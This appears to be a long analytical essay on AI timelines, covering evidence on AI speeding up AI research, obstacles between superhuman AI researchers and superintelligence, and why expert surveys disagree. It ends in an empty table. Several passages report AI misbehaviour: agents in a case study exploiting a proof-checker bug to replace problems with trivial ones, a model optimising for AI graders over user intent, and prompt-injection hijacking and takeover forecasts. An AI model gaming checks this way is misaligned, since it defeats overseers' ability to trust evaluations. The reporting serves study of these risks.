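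Extra compute also lowers the labour speedup required in Cotra's calculation. Under the square-root formula, doubling experimental compute halves it, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times. Anthropic's researchers could then have worked much more slowly than they report and still produced METR's doubling.

An acceleration that depends on chips is less likely to compound, because a company can copy its AI researchers far more easily than it can keep multiplying its chips. It is still reasonable to give AI credit for last year's extra compute as well, since its help made the extra experiments worthwhile.

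Tadepalli also thinks the reported speedups are too large to believe. In an earlier analysis, Tadepalli found that a sevenfold speedup in Greenblatt's model would produce an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6. But a company that really had a sevenfold speedup would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI.

The 98% figure follows if a team's output grows with the square root of its size, which is close to what Ord found for groups of AI agents. A company would then need $7^2 = 49$ times as many people to match a sevenfold speedup, so giving up AI would slow its research as much as losing 48 of every 49 researchers, or 98%. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would not agree to that trade.

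OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. As Tadepalli reports, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The same square-root rule turns the headcount answer into a speedup:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-0.4}} \approx 1.3$$

In Greenblatt's model, a speedup of that size makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher.

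The survey is imperfect evidence against METR because its answers leave out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.3 times as fast as they would be with no AI, the full speedup would be about 1.7, still far below 7 or 12. Also, the survey covers OpenAI, whose researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's.

### How far can staff reports be trusted?

The estimates of how much AI speeds up individual work differ by more than a factor of ten:

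| Evidence | Speedup |
|---|---|
| A METR study of coding, reported in February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| OpenAI's staff survey, as Tadepalli converts it | About 1.3, compared with using GPT-5.2 |
| Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour, cited in August 2026 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic's chat polls, October 2026 | Up to 12 |

These figures cover different kinds of work at different dates, and some of the differences between them reflect real change over time. The METR study's estimate is probably too low even for its own time, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

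The high figures have more serious problems. Anthropic's staff answered the chat polls with emoji reactions, and METR treats the results as very loose evidence. Asking people for a multiple may also inflate their answers. Tadepalli doubts that people who say "12 times" would describe themselves as 1,100% more productive. Tadepalli once finished a review in eight hours that might otherwise have taken a full working week, but that fivefold speedup was only on one task.

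METR (2026) had made a related criticism in its May review of an earlier Anthropic report. It objected to the size and wording of the report's staff survey, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such speedups.

Counting code doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

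The best defence of the staff reports is that they may be useful even if they are biased. In August, Lifland and colleagues noted that speedups reported by Anthropic's employees had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each time, the level is wrong but the rapid growth is real. The growth would be an illusion only if the exaggeration had also grown quickly. It could have, as excitement about AI research grew inside the company, but nobody has shown that it did.

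### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have measured

OpenAI reports a large change in how its researchers work and a smaller effect on overall progress. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

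In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) compared its researchers' use of AI agents with their output, including code, experiments and scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index. The agents' performance was uneven (the report is subtitled "The jagged frontier"), which is a reason to expect bottlenecks. When AI does some parts of research ten times as fast and others no faster, the slow parts soon take up most of the time.

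According to Tadepalli, Google DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. Yet its newest Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on many benchmarks, after many observers, including Tadepalli, had written the company off. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet determine which company is ahead. Tadepalli allows that Anthropic and OpenAI may have much better unreleased models, which would weaken the inference.

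Mowshowitz sees the disagreement differently. He notes that Anthropic and OpenAI employees had been warning for some time that progress was speeding up, and that Anthropic's estimate was already at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. He also thinks that the public evidence is only what Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and that the redacted evidence is stronger. METR's description of its evidence supports this, but critics haven't seen the full case they are arguing against.

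Tadepalli's figures imply a smaller speed-up than METR's central estimate of a factor of 2. If doubling experimental compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast, and AI labour multiplies that by 1.11, progress is about 1.4 times as fast overall. That matches what METR found when it included every developer's models, and is near the bottom of the range it considered plausible for Anthropic. For progress to be twice as fast, either AI must be helping far more than OpenAI's survey implies, or Anthropic's experimental compute must have grown much more than Tadepalli supposes.

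If AI labour is the main cause of the acceleration, progress should keep accelerating in 2027 even while Anthropic's supply of chips grows at its usual rate. If the main cause is that Anthropic moved more of its chips to experiments, the acceleration will fade, because a company that already uses half its chips for experiments can at most double that share. Anthropic could settle much of this argument by publishing how much computing power its experiments have used.

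## What could keep the gap open for years or decades?

An AI could be better than every human at AI research and still be bad at running a company or advising a patient. People who expect a short gap think it would soon fix its weaknesses, while those who expect a long one think better research can't fix some of them quickly.

In the AI Futures Project's terms, they disagree about how long it takes to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

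### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli thinks disagreements about superintelligence depend most on the step from faster AI research to gains in other fields. Someone with a long forecast can accept that AI is speeding up AI research but doubt that the gains will carry over to fields where AI needs data that an AI company's research doesn't produce. Tadepalli argues that METR's report on Anthropic gives such a person no reason to change their mind, because it covered only AI research.

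The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more research milestone. The model estimates how good AI is at AI research and converts the result into general ability, a conversion the paper describes as "very rough". The model assumes that SAR leads to TED-AI, so its forecasts aren't evidence that it will.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, finds the assumption reasonable partly because developers have overcome one supposed limitation of deep learning after another over the past decade. He takes two of the remaining limitations seriously: models don't keep learning while they work, and they need far more data than people do. But he suspects that AI could automate AI research despite both limitations, and that the automated researchers would soon find ways to overcome them.

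Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly argues that a company with an SAR can use it to build better AIs and so will quickly have TED-AI. He quotes a comment that intelligence is partly the ability to "patch the ways in which you are not intelligent".

Toner gives the automation of AI research as a typical reason people expect AI's unevenness to go away. She doubts the unevenness will disappear, but says they might be right. The argument is persuasive for weaknesses that a better algorithm would fix, but less so when the fix also requires waiting for a drug trial to finish or a business plan to succeed or fail.

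When Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project added retraining time to their model in August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, suspected that the model still left out other steps that can't happen in parallel. He gave a 25% chance that such steps would stretch the time from fully automated coding to TED-AI to at least six months. That figure is a guess, and nobody has the data to measure this.

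### Skills that a computer can't check

Research judgement includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It is a useful test of how much AI depends on automatic checking, because a computer can check only part of it.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge research proposals, a part of research that a computer can't check. They used Claude to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. In the final test, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, while human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

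Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2\%$$

Fable 5 therefore scored only about two standard deviations above chance. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

Users of Astra describe a similar weakness. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought models were past. He also finds Astra very good at producing output that an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user meant. If training on automatic grades is the cause, more of it could make AI better at work that can be graded automatically and worse at other work.

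TASTE scores may understate what models can do. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used little computing power and couldn't search the web. The test also measures agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see who was right. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them, but this seems unlikely to explain scores so close to what guessing would produce.

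When experiments produce a score, AI does far better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best of them.

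Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, and the best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the best models' research judgement has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has grown much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months since 2023.

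TASTE and TasteVal differ in many ways, but together they fit the view that AI learns judgement fastest where it gets a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. Much AI research involves problems like these, so their result makes an SAR look closer, but it is much weaker evidence about AI's judgement in management or law.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI can anticipate where research is going. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers available in 2025, and the study compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the right topics and general methods but rarely the specific approaches researchers took.

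Experts rated the AI proposals less likely to succeed than the human papers, without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. That is a bad sign for superintelligence, which should have good ideas that nobody else has had. But the experts were only predicting success, and an original idea might look bad to them.

AI also does worse on real work than its benchmark scores suggest. Forecasters often describe AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

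A factor of 33 is about five doublings. The AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time on benchmarks at about four months. If the horizon on real work grew at the same rate, it would be only 20 months behind the benchmarks. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks implied. If it doubled once a year, it would be five years behind.

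### Learning from experience

Language models don't permanently learn from the tasks they do. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, late 2025), Mollick argued that this might be harder to fix than developers expect. If so, AI could become superhuman in many areas without ever being able to do everything people can.

Toner gives the example of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University and has to use several awkward websites, know which guidance is out of date and find the right person to ask for an exception. None of this is intellectually difficult, but most of it isn't written down anywhere a model could read it. A new employee would learn it on the job. A developer could train an AI to do the job, but Toner expects that the developer would have to repeat most of the work for the next institution.

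Kokotajlo thinks workarounds may be enough, at least for AI research. An AI could keep enormous files of notes, and developers could update its weights regularly or quickly build practice tasks for whatever it was bad at. They could also train it on the experience of every deployed copy, which might make up for needing so much data to learn each lesson. He thinks AI could plausibly match human learning within a few years, but wouldn't be surprised if it had come only a small fraction of the way so far.

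Mollick also explains how a weakness that has lasted for years could disappear suddenly. He calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for a single problem that holds back a whole system. For example, AI could plan a good slide presentation long before it could draw one. When Google released a much better image generator, the whole task became possible at once. Memory could be another such problem, and companies are working hard on it. But Mollick expected each leap to leave new tasks that still needed people.

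Mollick has since become more optimistic about how quickly AI will improve, and in 2026 judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be close to AGI.

How much the lack of lasting learning matters depends partly on whether AI has to master every field separately. In an online discussion of how much research superintelligence would require, one commenter thought that it would have to, and that developers might spend decades on metallurgy, then more on plastic-moulding machines, and so on through the whole economy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that neither AI nor people learn this way. Language models can already answer textbook questions about moulding machines, though no AI researcher worked on that subject specifically. People can also run the machines, even though human brains evolved on the African savannah.

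The commenter answered that repeating what people have written may be much easier to learn than deep understanding. That is a fair reply to the example of language models, but not to the example of people, because a human brain can learn a new field without being redesigned, although it needs practice, often for years.

If AI could learn from practice as efficiently as people do, developers could put a copy in every trade at once and pool what the copies learned. A thousand copies that each spent a year in a hospital would together have a thousand years of clinical experience. AI might then match experts in most fields within a few years, and pass them soon afterwards. If it can't learn that way, developers will have to find or create training data for each field, which is much closer to what the commenter described.

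### Waiting for results

Some knowledge is slow to acquire however good the learner is. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms very quickly, but could confirm them only as fast as the chemical reactions and biological processes involved.

More copies don't necessarily help. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish running more experiments at once from having more rounds in which to learn from the results. If a skill takes $k$ rounds of trial and correction, and each round takes time $\tau$ to produce a result, the learning takes at least

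$$T = k\tau$$

Suppose a business strategy takes two years to succeed or fail, and an AI needs five rounds of trying strategies and learning from the results to become better than the best executives. Those five rounds would take ten years, whether the AI tried ten strategies in each round or ten million. Trying more strategies in each round might reduce the number of rounds it needed, and records of old strategies could replace some rounds. But records don't show what would have happened if the company had done something else.

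Simulations can shorten the wait. Genewein and colleagues note that wherever a good simulator exists, developers can produce more data by using more computing power. But nobody can simulate a complicated organism or the weather precisely for long, and a company's customers are probably no easier to simulate. Genewein and colleagues are also fairly optimistic about the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of good human writing to train on. They think shortages of data may slow AI without stopping it. Training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse, but a model can use extra computing power to improve its answers, and its developers can then train the next model on those.

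Slow institutions delay the benefits of superintelligence more than superintelligence itself, which most definitions base on what AI can do. Mollick writes that even if AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, clinical trials will still need patients, and regulators will still have to review the results. Such delays lengthen the gap only if AI needs the trial results to improve.

### AI as a normal technology

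The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is on its way to becoming a superintelligent species. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

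They argue in part that some tasks, such as forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests, leave little room to do better than trained people. Even if they are right, an AI could match people at persuasion and far exceed them at most other things. Whether that would be superintelligence depends on how many exceptions "virtually all tasks" allows.

Narayanan made a separate argument in September 2026, in response to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its research AI had automated. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks, so they would continue to limit the speed of the whole process. He doesn't think progress would suddenly jump even if AI did 100% of the specified tasks.

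His main precedent is software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code yet still need engineers. These teams release software moderately faster, but it isn't clear that users are much better off. He also argues that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas.

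Tests by Narayanan's group found that AI agents had limited creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but his argument no longer depends on those limits because developers might soon overcome them.

AI might also take over the work in between. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 reviews of medical research in two days, which would normally have taken about 12 years of work. A person still had to step in when it couldn't open supplementary files or when scientists had to be emailed for unpublished data. Today's agents can do both. If developers keep automating these remaining tasks, AI will eventually be able to do the whole job. Narayanan's precedent shows that this takes longer than automating the main task, but not how much longer.

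By definition, an SAR would have no such leftover work in AI research, so Narayanan's argument is mainly a reason to expect SAR later than the AI Futures Project does. It is also a reason to expect a delay between SAR and TED-AI, because every other profession has leftover work of its own.

### Money, chips and harder research

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argued for a much slower path in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He expects AI progress to keep depending on more computing power and data, and doubts that software research alone can sustain an explosion. Computing power can't keep growing at its recent rate for long, because even the world's biggest companies would be unable to afford it.

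Genewein and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this would matter. They estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Each year, better chips multiply it by about 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

If spending kept growing at its current rate for ten more years, it would multiply by about 9,500, which is hard to imagine. But even if it stopped growing now, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of just under three.

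That makes the gap longer, but not by decades. Erdil would be right about the gap only if algorithms also improved much more slowly once spending levelled off. This might happen if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms.

It is also unclear how much more capable a thousandfold increase in computing power would make AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *The shape of AGI* (2023) that ability grows only with the logarithm of computing power. GPT-4 took an estimated 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and Barak compared the difference in ability to that between a college student and a high-school student. He defined AGI as AI that only has to beat the median worker at most tasks in most remote jobs. He expected AI to stay better than people at some things and worse at others long after that point, perhaps for longer than it took to reach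 AGI.

Barak assumed that the effective compute for a given budget would take five to ten years to grow tenfold. At a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, it takes about 18 months. His argument may still be right about the shape of AI's progress, but it would now imply a gap several times shorter than he expected.

Research also gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. A company whose researchers are AIs could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computing power from other work, though this would help only with the thinking, not with the experiments.

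### Can AI go beyond human ideas?

Current AI learns mostly from concepts that people have put into words. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote Genewein and colleagues' report, suggests that this could create an "abstraction barrier". AI might apply superhuman speed and memory to human concepts but be unable to form fundamentally new concepts from raw observation.

The report illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward in that text. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. It would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, which took people centuries to develop by testing ideas against the world.

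The comparison is a little unfair, because no single person could have done it either. A better test would be whether a large group of AIs with laboratories could form new concepts faster than human scientists. Genewein and colleagues accept that groups of AIs might become superintelligent even if the barrier kept each one near human level.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle whether the barrier is real, because the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, so an AI limited by the barrier could have found it. If the barrier is real, AI might be far better than humans at mathematics while the speed of experiments still limited progress in physics.

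Genewein and colleagues also consider whether large pretrained neural networks are the wrong basis for human-level AI. Such networks still make up facts, and attackers can take control of them with instructions hidden in a web page or document. Toner expects these attacks to keep AI more useful for some work than for other work, because an army has enemies who will try to trick its AI, while a team of scientists can work without that threat. Both problems have become less serious with each generation of AI, and Genewein and colleagues can't tell whether that will continue or whether AI will need a fundamentally different design.

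### Who grades a superhuman AI?

Developers need a way to judge whether a new AI is better than the last. They can compare its work with experts' work until it reaches human level. After that, experts may be unable to tell a brilliant plan from one that only looks brilliant. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and warn that AI self-improvement could stall unless it is solved.

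Automatic checks work only if they have no loopholes. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

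AI can help write new tests and look for cheating, as the objecting agents did. Developers could also judge AI by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which would be hard to fake but slow to measure. Genewein and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved. It may be the most important obstacle to very fast takeoffs, because it gets worse as AI improves.

### Before human level or after it?

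Whether these obstacles lengthen the gap or only delay its start depends on what counts as human-level AI. If AI has to match the top experts at virtually everything, TED-AI is the first human-level AI, and the years between SAR and TED-AI come before the gap. The gap then runs from TED-AI to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If human-level AI only has to match the median person at most tasks, the gap may start before SAR and include all the years between SAR and TED-AI.

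| Obstacle | If human level means the median person at most tasks | If human level means the top experts at virtually everything |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that a computer can't check | Mostly lengthens the gap | Delays human-level AI, then lengthens the gap |
| No lasting learning | Mostly lengthens the gap | Delays human-level AI |
| Slow results from the real world | Mostly lengthens the gap | Delays human-level AI, then lengthens the gap |
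| Abstraction barrier | Lengthens the gap | Delays human-level AI in fields where experts form new concepts, then lengthens the gap |
| Evaluation problem | Lengthens the gap | Lengthens the gap |
| Tasks with little room above trained people | Can keep the gap open forever if superintelligence needs a wide lead at them | The same |
| Limits on money, chips and energy; harder research; an inadequate type of AI | Depends on when they occur | Depends on when they occur |
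| Deliberate slowdown | Depends on when it occurs | Depends on when it occurs |

A deliberate slowdown is the only obstacle in the table that people could choose. Genewein and colleagues think that a serious accident or a public backlash could lead governments to limit AI's capabilities, though competition between countries might prevent such limits. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make an SAR safe. A pause before human-level AI would delay the start of the gap, while a pause just after it could lengthen the gap for as long as governments could enforce it.

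## Why do forecasts of superintelligence differ by decades?

A forecast of superintelligence combines two forecasts, one for the date of human-level AI and one for the length of the gap that follows. Two people who both expect superintelligence in 2045 disagree about both parts if one expects human-level AI in 2028 and the other in 2044. Most published forecasts give only one part. Some surveys of AI researchers give both, because they include a direct question about the gap.

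### What researchers expect after human-level AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, about a decade before ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040. For AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, the median estimates were a 10% chance within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30.

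A simple assumption turns these answers into a typical gap. Suppose AI that has reached human level has the same chance of becoming superintelligent in every year that follows. The chance that the gap has ended after $t$ years is then

$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the number of years needed for a 50% chance. A 75% chance within 30 years makes $h$ 15 years. The formula then gives a 9% chance within two years, close to the 10% that respondents chose, so the median answers show no special expectation of a sudden takeoff.

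The four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed disagreed widely with one another, which the overall medians don't show. The last column of the table gives each group's median date for human-level AI plus $h$. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate of when a group would expect superintelligence.

| Group | Respondents | Human-level AI | Gap over within 2 years | Gap over within 30 years | $h$ | Rough date of superintelligence |
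|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 9 years | 2049 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 23 years | 2071 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 26 years | 2076 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 30 years | 2080 |

The AGI conference-goers' forecasts of superintelligence differ from those of the most-cited researchers by about 31 years. Ten of those years come from when each group expects human-level AI, and the other 21 come from how long each expects the step from there to superintelligence to take. Both groups answered the same questions, so they probably disagreed about AI itself. However, the groups are small, and people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to be unusually optimistic about it.

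*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Its first milestone was much harder to reach, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" without human help. Such machines would already count as superintelligent under the less demanding definitions. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that they would be possible by 2047.

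The median respondent then gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of that milestone, and a 60% chance within 30 years. By the same formula, the 60% estimate makes $h$ about 23 years. The formula fits less well here, because that value gives only a 6% chance within two years, compared with the respondent's 10%.

These views about the gap have changed slowly. In 2016, when Grace and colleagues first asked, the median answers were 10% and 50%. The two-year figure has not changed since, while the forecast date of the first milestone has moved from 2061 to 2047. Almost all of that shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT.

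Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the main argument for a short gap, which is that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct.

### Every task by 2047, but every job by 2116

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every *task*.

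Neither milestone requires AI to be far better than people, so those 69 years are not the gap between human-level and superhuman AI. They are also not the time that businesses would need to adopt the technology, because Grace and colleagues told both groups of respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, nevertheless describes the later date as including economic deployment.

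Taken literally, the two dates should be almost the same. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and carrying them out. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do all of the tasks in this job and every other. The date for every occupation therefore shouldn't be later than the date for every task.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much, but the questions differed in two ways that could matter. Before giving a date for every occupation, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job may well choose a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the people forecasting tasks were told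 to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The effect also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, where the two dates were again more than 60 years apart. The gap shrinks to ten years for early dates, since respondents gave a 10% chance that every task would be automated by 2027 and the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2037.

Even when the definition stays the same, the format of a question can change the answer by many years. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents probabilities, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the others dates and asked how likely the milestone was by each one. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The 2047 forecast combines answers from both formats.

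Researchers who analyse a survey also have to choose how to summarise it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the average. Grace and colleagues had only three points from each respondent, so they fitted a curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

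### Newer surveys and prediction sites

Users of the prediction site Metaculus have changed their forecasts much faster than researchers have. Their median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and, according to Sarma and colleagues, about 2033 by early 2026. A prediction site needs a test that somebody can check, so its definition of AGI is narrower and easier to meet than many others. Its dates are therefore probably earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. The forecast also covers only the start of the gap between human-level and superhuman AI.

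*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as the public. Its experts disagreed widely about particular achievements. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. (The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.)

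Staff at the AI company Anthropic expect faster AI progress than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the company, found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

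Anthropic's staff use newer models and see unreleased ones, so they may know something the public doesn't. Their jobs also involve a lot of programming and research, which AI does unusually well. And people who expected little from AI probably wouldn't have joined the company.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then much earlier between April 2025 and November 2026. In its first scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes over its own development in 2027. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within that year (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

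The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence. Many readers mistook it for the team's median, the date by which they thought superintelligence was more likely than not, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

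A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median year. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and 2030 a 10% chance each, and spread the rest over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

Most of the later updates are for Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which comes before top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

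| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

When the group published the later dates at the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that it had postponed its predictions. In a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group said that some of the reports had attributed to Kokotajlo numbers that were Lifland's, which its website showed by default. The group admitted that it had not made its old medians or its new most likely year easy to find, so readers could easily have compared a most likely year with a median and overestimated the delay.

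By April the dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave two main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought, about every four months rather than every five and a half by Kokotajlo's estimate. Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to those that take one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

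METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the largest change. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts, the group's current ones, are for AI that at least matches top experts, so anyone who thinks superintelligence requires a wide lead over those experts would have to add more time.

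### Other forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He counts both an SAR and a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as forms of superintelligence. By that definition, an AI that is superhuman only at AI research could end the gap before any AI matches the top experts in other fields.

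Mowshowitz also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. By Patel's definition, a superintelligence only has to match the best experts in every field, so his date is comparable with a forecast for TED-AI.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Forecasting a takeover is different from forecasting human-level AI or superintelligence, because a takeover depends on what AI systems try to do and how well people guard against it, and it might not require AI that is better than people at everything.

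By April 2025, Demis Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had all predicted that AGI would arrive within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Read literally, Hassabis's standard for AGI is as high as Patel's for superintelligence.

The table separates the two parts of each forecast. A dash means that the forecast has no headline figure for that part.

| Forecast | Date made | Human-level AI | Gap or date of superintelligence |
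|---|---|---|---|
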